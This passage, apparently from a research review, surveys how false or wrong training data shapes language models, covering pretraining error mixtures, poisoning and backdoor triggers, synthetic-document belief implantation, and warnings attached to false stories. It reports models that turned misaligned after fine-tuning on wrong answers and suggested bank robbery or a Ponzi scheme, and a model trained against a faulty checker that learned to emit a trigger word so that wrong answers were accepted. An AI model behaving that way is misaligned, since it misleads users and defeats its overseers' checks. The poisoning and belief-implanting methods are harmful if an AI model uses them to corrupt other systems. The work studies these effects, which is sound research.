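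This split still helps a user who sees only the greedy answer. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a false rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still held 36.1% of the probability, more than the 20% its frequency would predict.

Models favoured consistent errors more often as those errors became more common. The smallest models trained on text where each problem had either a correct or a false solution. They gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The formula predicts an abrupt switch to the false solution once errors exceed half of the solutions. The change was more gradual in these models, presumably because their probabilities varied from problem to problem.

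### The withdrawn compression explanation

Krestnikov first explained the preference for correct solutions by compression. A model that predicts text well amounts to a compact description of it. One rule describes all the correct solutions, but a model has to store random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is as compact as the true one, so compression favours neither. If this were right, the preference for correct solutions should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

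One test used several false rules for each type of problem and chose among them at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score of a 3.5-million-parameter model from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule split the probability of the errors between two answers without reducing the total. Krestnikov originally treated the jump in the pairwise score as the main evidence for compression.

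The other test used a single false rule of adjustable complexity, which added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution's lead over the wrong solution in the training text increased, and at 86 million parameters the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. When every wrong answer the table could produce was counted, the share instead fell slightly, to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

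The one-entry table was an exception: although it is a consistent false rule, the correct solution held 55.6% of the probability against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Unlike the other rules, it corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the exception. In another variant, which linked the false rules to checks in other types of problem, models preferred the correct solution in 60.5 to 70.9% of pairs, but Krestnikov did not measure its share of the probability. That share would matter for facts about the world, because a false capital conflicts with a great deal of other text.

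### Errors that a model can predict

The effect of wrong answers seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the question. Krestnikov tested this with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters that used the architecture of the open model Qwen3. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov used a different method to select one for each version of the training text. The models were then tested on new problems.

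| How the training text selected the wrong answer | Share held by the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 48.6–49.2% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers, which no model learned to use | 53.2–56.1% |
| One false rule throughout, with a single wrong answer | 49.3–50.7% |

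The rows for two and three digits cover only the two smallest models, while the other rows include models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. In the fifth row, the errors followed a strict rule, but the models never learned it, and the result was the same as for random errors. Errors are therefore consistent for a model only if it can discover the pattern.

In the one-digit version, models with 474 million parameters still gave the right answer 65.1% of the probability when it was compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected. The right answer's overall share fell below 50% because the other possible wrong answers also had some probability, so that share does not show that the models favoured the false system. They may have been less confident in the arithmetic, which Krestnikov could not distinguish from a shift towards the false system. The random and one-digit versions also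 contained different problems.

"The capital of France is Copenhagen" is an easy error to predict because the same question always has the same wrong answer. In these experiments, when such errors appeared as often as the correct answers, the models did not clearly favour the correct answers. The models were small by current standards, and all the evidence comes from one family of mathematical texts.

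### A Wikipedia in which France becomes Japan

Krestnikov tested ordinary prose by training models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half original and half altered. In one version, the alterations followed a single scheme, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models showed no preference for the real text, assigning the original a higher probability than the altered version in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs. The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer, and too few pairs had equal lengths to correct for this properly.

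When random names replaced the originals, the models chose the original paragraph in about 70% of pairs. Each paragraph could change in a huge number of ways, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would have chosen the original in nearly every pair. The 70% result therefore isn't evidence of a preference for truth.

The consistent version is an imperfect test of the Copenhagen example. It changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true. Replacing names throughout a text preserves many of the relations between them, so the altered paragraphs contradict one another much less than a single false claim about a capital would contradict the rest of the web.

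### False claims in a large body of ordinary text

In the experiments above, errors made up a large part of the training data, but other researchers have mixed a tiny share of false or biased statements into ordinary text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from text that favoured one side in 100 comparisons. Half of the comparisons were between competing products. The other half were factual, and for these the text always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

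The researchers then trained the models further as helpful and harmless chatbots, without any of the false statements. On questions worded differently from those in pretraining, the altered models still preferred the chosen answers more often than unaltered ones did, so they had generalised from the falsehoods. The mixture formula doesn't account for this generalisation. The increase was at most about 25 percentage points and appeared for both products and facts. When asked about the areas of Texas and California, one 7-billion-parameter model said Texas was slightly smaller and invented figures for both.

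False statements making up 0.1% of the training text could be enough to change the answer to a factual question, because the mixture formula includes only the text relevant to that question. In 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million. Divided equally among 100 comparisons, that is a million tokens each, enough for 20,000 statements of 50 tokens. Ordinary text rarely compares the weights of hippos and elephants, so the false statements could easily have outnumbered the true ones for that question.

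By this formula, the effect should have been larger. The later chatbot training may have weakened it. Other text about the same subjects may also have supported the right answers, since many pages give an elephant's weight without mentioning hippos. Everest is a harder case for the formula, because a great many pages call it the world's highest mountain. If false statements changed that answer, their effect may have been larger than the formula predicts from their number. The researchers did not count the true statements in the training text, and they report averages over all the factual comparisons, so their results don't show whether this happened.

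In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of biased training text changes with model size. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with text that favoured one company over a competitor, which made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The biased text clearly shifted the models' preferences, and the shift was roughly the same at every model size, especially at the higher proportions.

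Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed more of the effect from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The effect concerned matters of opinion, which have no true answer for the model to learn from other text. If the claim were instead a false one about a well-known fact, more of the other text would contradict it.

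### Why a fixed number of documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of altered text can matter very little. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce meaningless text after a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. At every size, 100 altered documents were too few but 250 were enough, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

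This follows from the same formula as the claim that false statements must outnumber true ones, though the two seem to conflict. If the phrase never occurs in ordinary text, all the training text that follows it comes from the 250 documents. They make up 100% of the relevant text however large the collection is, so adding ordinary text cannot dilute them. The formula doesn't predict how many examples a real model needs to learn the association, which in these experiments was between 100 and 250.

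The experiments also support the assumption that large models distinguish contexts finely. In a variant with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the phrase made the model switch from English to German, but a similar-looking phrase did not, and the model's other output stayed in English. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the association, even though that text never contradicted it. An ideal model would not lose the association, so real models can be somewhat less vulnerable than the formula suggests if the false text comes early in training.

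Souly and colleagues studied a behaviour tied to a rare phrase, so their figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many false pages it takes to change a fact. Comparison with Graf and colleagues suggests that the two cases would differ when ordinary text on the same subject competes with the false pages. Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more text, so the same percentage meant 20 times as many biased statements for the largest model as for the smallest, yet the effect was about the same. The formula predicts this if ordinary text about the two companies grows along with the collection and competes with the biased statements.

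False facts should fall between these cases. A fixed number of false pages might change what a model learns about an obscure fact, however large the collection, but for a well-known fact the number would have to grow with the collection.

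## Experiments that fine-tune trained models on false facts and wrong answers

Pretraining a new model for every experiment is expensive, so many researchers fine-tune an already trained model on wrong data instead. The results range from lasting false beliefs and malicious advice to almost no harm. Much of the difference comes from what the model learns from the wrong data, which can be a new fact, a new habit of answering, or only the format of a task it can already do.

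Fine-tuning differs from the case in the hypothesis because the wrong data comes last, usually with little true text to offset it. An ideal model trained only on examples that name Copenhagen would never answer Paris, but a real model starts from its pretrained parameters, and a short fine-tuning run moves them only part of the way. These experiments therefore measure how much false text it takes to overwrite existing knowledge.

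### Invented documents that take a false claim for granted

In synthetic-document fine-tuning, researchers continue training a finished model on thousands of invented news articles, textbook pages and papers that all treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to teach 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true and had another language model write 40,000 documents set in that world. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and the researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

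Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. One false claim they tested was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model about it directly, then gave it tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false, or by having a second model argue with it for four turns. They then trained probes to check whether the model's internal activations represented the claim as true.

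| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a probe still identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Yes |
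| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Sometimes gave way | Yes |

The last column comes from a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which learned 20 false and 20 true claims together. A probe can detect a difference unrelated to disbelief, such as a trace of the documents' unusual style, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the model rejected the claim.

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Testing a model with only one kind of question can therefore mislead researchers about what fine-tuning has changed.

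Slocum and colleagues taught six of the false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason step by step, and let it write up to 1,200 tokens before answering. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the effect of the false claims, and the model changed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases. In one example, it wrote out the usual advice to bake at 350°F and still answered 450°F.

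Fine-tuning on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description was about as effective as fine-tuning on 40,000 varied documents at changing answers to direct questions, but it had much less effect on tasks that used the claim indirectly. Training on many copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" might likewise change a model's answer to a plain geography question without changing its travel advice.

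### Could this work for the capital of France?

False claims were harder to teach when the original model gave them a lower probability. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions about each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well fine-tuning implanted the 24 claims. Implanting a claim typically began to work at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious claims benefited from more. Egregious claims also depended more on having many different documents. With the same length of training, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced agreement with one such claim from 80% to 50%.

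A false capital of France would belong with the egregious claims. Tian and Rizoiu needed only 1,000 statements to make their models give a false capital a higher probability than the true one, but this is a much easier test to pass than an argument or an indirect task. The two studies suggest that fine-tuning can easily change a model's greedy answer to a direct question about the capital. Its other knowledge, such as where the French president lives, would probably still imply that the capital is Paris.

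In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false claims so that it would adopt any new claim placed in its prompt. One test claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They report results by category rather than for this claim alone, but egregious claims were among the hardest for the model to maintain when a user contradicted them.

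In experiments by Slocum and colleagues on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Mohri and colleagues found that junk text did less harm to larger models. The hypothesis predicts this contrast, although the first result comes from fine-tuning and the second from pretraining.

A model trained on a new claim may pass tests of belief in it and still keep older associations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tests as acceptable. The model then defended this view, even in debate. But when they later rewarded it for cheating, it still began to misbehave in unrelated situations, as if cheating remained a sign of bad character. Documents that linked cheating to new ethical stances, without contradicting an existing association,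 did steer its later behaviour as intended.

### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

Teaching a model one false claim can affect its answers about other things. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River. The fine-tuning documents did not mention these things, so the mixture formula does not predict the change.

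Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one field can make it behave badly in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then gave it 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, most of them unrelated to that field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this behaviour emergent misalignment. Models trained on correct answers did not develop it.

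Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total number of examples at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, whereas code with security flaws had to make up 75%. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, a model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers.

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write such answers. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% probability to writing as a reckless adviser and 99% to writing as a careful one. The reckless adviser gives a certain bad answer half the time, and the careful adviser gives it once in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, a single bad answer raises the probability of the reckless adviser to 83%. A reckless adviser would also answer other questions badly, so the model's answers to those questions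 get worse too. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss on bad advice by making a reckless adviser more probable, though it does not literally carry out this calculation.

Evidence from the models' activations supports this account. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Shifting the original model's activations along that direction made it give misaligned answers, and shifting the fine-tuned models' activations the opposite way suppressed such answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a similar set of directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

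Wrong answers need not be dangerous to cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on one level at a time. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to more than 60% after training on the worst, although the model's general abilities barely changed.

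The models gave wrong answers to new open-ended questions in the same field, but they still assigned higher probability to the right answers in multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions could therefore miss the damage. Mohri and colleagues used such questions alongside the log loss.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that misalignment comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false. To test this, they fine-tuned models on false versions of 12 news events, using two kinds of data. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome, and the other from a model given a detailed description of a world in which that outcome was true. They removed the instruction and the description before fine-tuning. Training on the detailed-world data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the data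 from direct instruction, misalignment rose with how strongly a probe still favoured the truth, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

If this explanation is right, an implausible claim such as the one about Copenhagen could be both harder to teach and more disruptive than a plausible one. The evidence is thin, because it covers only 12 events and the datasets differed in wording as well as in how convincing they were. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. However, the obviously wrong advice led to more absurd answers, which they did not count as misaligned.

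Screening for harmful content would probably not catch these errors. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false news dataset, because little in them looked dangerous. It is less clear whether such errors would have the same effect in pretraining, where bad advice appears among good advice and the context often shows what sort of person wrote it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad ones.

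### Wrong labels for tasks a model can already do

Wrong labels do less harm when fine-tuning mainly needs to show a model which task to perform. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned large models on labels produced by smaller models, including the smaller models' mistakes. The large models consistently outperformed the smaller ones, often by a wide margin on standard language tasks.

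The results were much weaker for reward modelling, where a model predicts which chatbot answer people will prefer. The larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and correct labels would have given 80%, the larger model would score about 62%. In chess, the larger models did fairly well when the teacher was not much smaller, but they did worse as the difference in size grew.

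A student can do better than its teacher if it already knows things that the teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain over the teacher to the student's misfit, which is how far its answers remain from the teacher's labels after training. A student that copies every label, errors included, has no misfit and does no better than its teacher. Krestnikov's pretraining experiments are consistent with this, since wrong answers did more harm when the model could predict them from the question.

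In *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain assumptions ordinary fine-tuning cannot avoid copying the teacher's errors. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely fine-tuning follows the teacher's labels, and let σ² be the variance of the random errors in them. The student's expected squared error is then at least α²σ² plus a term for what it has failed to learn. That term disappears only at α = 1, where the student inherits all the noise. But the proof measures the student's error on the same questions it was trained on, with one noisy label for each. It therefore leaves out averaging over many similar questions, which is the main way random errors usually cancel.

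Somerstep and colleagues' remedy is to have the stronger model rewrite the labels. In one example, they wanted to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, using answers from the smaller Falcon-7B. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. When given several of Falcon's other answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 picked up the style and correctly named Paul Newman. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the rewritten answers. Falcon's answers were useful as examples of style even when they were wrong, provided that GPT-3.5 didn't have to learn the facts from them.

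Wrong labels can reduce performance in ordinary fine-tuning. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a comparison by Li and Sen, who added wrong labels, grammatical errors or typing errors to the data for three families of language models on three tasks. Wrong labels reduced performance the most. This comparison is close to the one in the hypothesis, because typing errors change the inputs and wrong labels change the answers. But it is hard to compare equal amounts of the two, because a model can still learn the right answer from a misspelt question, while a wrong label gives it a wrong answer even when the question is clear.

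### Solutions that end in wrong answers

Long worked solutions are an even better example of useful wrong data. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They sorted these attempts into 22,222 solutions with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, then fine-tuned several models on one set or the other. Models trained only on the wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on the right ones, and their improvement over the original models was 94.7% as large.

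The models had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the solutions mainly taught the models to work step by step with knowledge they already had. A single slip can make a long solution wrong, so most of its tokens may still be sensible continuations of the preceding text. According to the mixture formula, only the few wrong steps should do harm, and these may be spread across many different mistakes.

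Wrong solutions became less useful as the number of correct ones grew. With only 512 correct solutions, adding five wrong ones for each raised a small model's average score on five mathematics tests from 20.4% to 26.4%. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave a score of 50.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while training on only the 421 correct ones gave 43.3%. Filtering removed many long attempts at difficult problems and more than half of the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. The difference is also only two of the competition's 30 problems.

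*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that wrong solutions from a more capable model sometimes taught a model more than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this to the wrong solutions being closer to what the model being trained would have written itself. This result complicates the contrast between covariate shift and conditional shift. Human and machine solutions are different continuations of the same problem, so the human ones count as a conditional shift even though they are correct.

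These wrong solutions may look so harmless because they were all honest attempts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead asked a model for incorrect solutions and then made them worse. Training on the worst of these caused widespread misalignment. Yu and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they measured mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, but not misconduct.

Tests of final answers can also miss poor reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that even a model trained on valid reasoning sometimes used invalid steps to reach right answers, and did so more often on problems harder than those in its training data. More than half of the invalid solutions contained no syntax or arithmetic errors. Models trained on wrong solutions could therefore have learned flawed methods that don't show up in their scores.

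### Random and incorrect rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Errors enter the training signal when the checker marks an answer incorrectly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the number.

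If the errors are random, the useful signal is the chance that a right answer earns a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. Reversing 40% of the rewards leaves a signal of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so right answers still become more likely relative to wrong ones, but more slowly. In one study from the survey, Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. At 50% the signal is zero, and the model learned nothing. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where the signal should still have been 0.4, so the formula does not hold for every model.

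Errors that a model can exploit are far more damaging. In another experiment, a faulty checker accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained a trigger. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to produce it, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. This resembles the damage from a consistent false rule in pretraining, except that the model had to produce the trigger by chance before training could reinforce it.

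Wrong answer keys often do less harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model never has to copy them. If the key gives a random wrong number, the model's answers will rarely match it, so usually none of them is rewarded and the question has no effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the answer keys wrong. With 90% wrong, about 120 problems still had correct keys, but the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem.

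When researchers used the model's own mistakes as wrong answer keys, some of its answers matched those keys, and training reinforced the mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the performance loss grew from 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which were unrelated to its answers, raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have improved partly because it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that during such training the contaminated model became better at predicting the test answers but worse at predicting the questions, which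 suggests that it was recalling memorised answers.

Format may explain some of the rest. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models depend heavily on how the prompt is written, so training that only fixes the format can look like an improvement in mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random rewards can strengthen any useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. The paper reports training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes.

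*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained models on freshly generated calculations that they could not have memorised, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best. When the researchers inverted the rewards, so that wrong answers scored higher than right ones, performance quickly collapsed. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate advice on health, law and car maintenance, and as training went on it gave more and more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character.

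## Whether a warning or a named source protects the model

Much of the false text on the web comes with a clue that it is false. Fact-checkers repeat rumours to deny them, and satirical articles appear under the names of newspapers that readers know to be satirical. According to the mixture formula, an ideal model would use such clues, so false claims that appear only after a warning would not change its answers to questions asked without one.

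Real models do not reliably behave this way. A model fine-tuned on a false story usually treats the story as true, even when the training data includes explicit warnings that it is false. Other markers do affect what a model learns, including some that are only random strings of characters.

### False stories with warnings attached

In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was made up. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim's documents and asked each copy 50 questions, including some designed to detect a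 model that repeats a claim without believing it.

| What the model was given | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also gave the true version, such as the real winner | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with the denial inside the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
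| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without fine-tuning | 15.3% |

The warnings reduced belief by less than four percentage points, and adding more of them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, belief rose from 12% to over 97% after training on documents that called the claim fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true. The warnings also had little effect on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1.

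The last row of the table shows that the model understood the warnings when they were in its prompt. But models do not discount unreliable sources perfectly, even when the prompt describes them as unreliable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards the answer a predictor recommended when the prompt described that predictor as right 0% of the time. They should have ruled that answer out.

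Denials inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better. They change the answer y, so the model learns a true statement, whereas a warning at the top of a document changes only the context x, and the model still learns to continue with "won". The 7% figure came from a test with documents that said an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. In open-ended answers, the fine-tuned model denied that he was a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. When Mayne and colleagues stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

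A similar association can exist without any fine-tuning on false claims. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how two pretrained models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, represent statements about cities and countries. The internal direction that separated true statements from false ones depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Other probes could detect the negation, so the information was present in the models but did not affect that direction.

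Warnings can also fail to stop a model from copying bad behaviour. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to respond this way. The model became misaligned about as often as it did when trained without the warnings, but this was not true of some other models.

This is a failure of robustness to covariate shift, because training on the documents with warnings changed the model's answers to plain test questions, even though the contexts were different. However, the evidence comes only from fine-tuning.

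### Why the model ignores the warning

A model can fit the warned documents by learning that Sheeran won, or by learning that a certain kind of made-up document describes him as the winner. Mayne and colleagues argue that training is biased towards the first solution.

To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on warned documents about an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015. They mixed in the original model's answers to 150 questions. These answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents without believing that the eruption happened. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers. When the researchers removed those answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

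Both solutions reach the same loss on the documents, so that loss doesn't favor the solution consistent with the warning. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is only partial, because they don't know where the bias comes from.

The repeated warnings made up a much larger share of the text but were no more effective. This counts against the suggestion in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) that the warnings may have too few tokens compared with the rest of the document.

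Penman also found a way to make the smaller Qwen3-8B learn a story as fiction. After ordinary fine-tuning on the Sheeran documents, the model treated the claim as false in 22% of answers, with or without warnings. Penman then trained small networks to adjust each update to the model's parameters, so that the fine-tuned model would answer like one whose prompt identifies the documents as fiction. With these adjustments, it treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of answers, although the documents had no warnings and the small networks had not been trained on that claim. For the invented dentist, the figure was 76%, compared with 0% for ordinary training with warnings. Qwen3-8B can therefore store a story as fiction, but ordinary training on labelled text does not usually make it do so.

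Critics have asked why models treat Harry Potter as fictional if they ignore such labels. One reply is that much ordinary text calls him a character in a book, which works more like a denial inside the sentence than a warning at the top of a page. Mayne and colleagues recall an unpublished run in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence, and belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero.

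Another suggestion is that the models are reasoning sensibly, because people rarely deny things that nobody believes, so an emphatic denial can be evidence that there was something to deny. But the same reasoning would apply equally to "Ed Sheeran did not win", which the models learned correctly.

The method of fine-tuning may also matter. Mayne and colleagues trained small sets of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. Varying the number of added parameters made little difference, but they did not try training the whole model.

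Retracted scientific papers could provide a natural test, because publishers usually leave the text intact and add a notice. In rough early experiments by the same researchers, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, even though they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This is weak evidence, since the pretraining data may also have included copies without the notice.

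### Sources that a model learns to trust

Models can learn which sources to trust if the rest of the training text shows which ones are right. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements linking made-up names to famous people, for example that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings. The training data also included questions about the names, with answers that always agreed with the statements that began with the first string and contradicted those that began with the second.

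In a second round of fine-tuning, the model saw new statements, each marked with one of the two strings, but no questions. When it later answered questions about these statements, it made more use of those from the reliable source. The strings meant nothing before training, so the model must have learned the difference in the first round.

The effect was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. Marking a source as unreliable did not entirely block its claims. In the first round of training, the model did slightly worse on names with false statements than on names with no statements. When asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did better on new statements that began with a third, unfamiliar string than on those from the reliable source. This result remains unexplained, and it reversed when the researchers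 combined the two rounds of training.

Pretrained models already prefer some styles of writing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of pairs. It preferred correctly spelled biographies to badly spelled ones in 59.5% of pairs. The preference for newspaper style was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it did not come from a match in style between training and test.

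They also created new preferences by attributing biographies to invented newspapers. If one newspaper usually agreed with the other biographies in the training data, the model also favoured it on people for whom there was no other evidence. These preferences may help a model when true and false claims are about equally common. But a model with a 64% preference still goes the other way on more than a third of the pairs, so the preference would offer little protection against a falsehood that greatly outnumbered the truth.

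In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest a more general account, in which a model groups together authors who tend to be right, infers from the context which group is writing, and answers accordingly. Fine-tuning the Alpaca model on true answers to questions about common misconceptions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning it on false answers lowered that share to 10%. A probe could also predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be truthful, though only somewhat better than chance.

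The gain was smaller on another collection of misconceptions (from 54% to 59%) and within the margin of error. Many of the original questions also contained a false assumption, so the model could have improved partly by learning to answer "no" more often.

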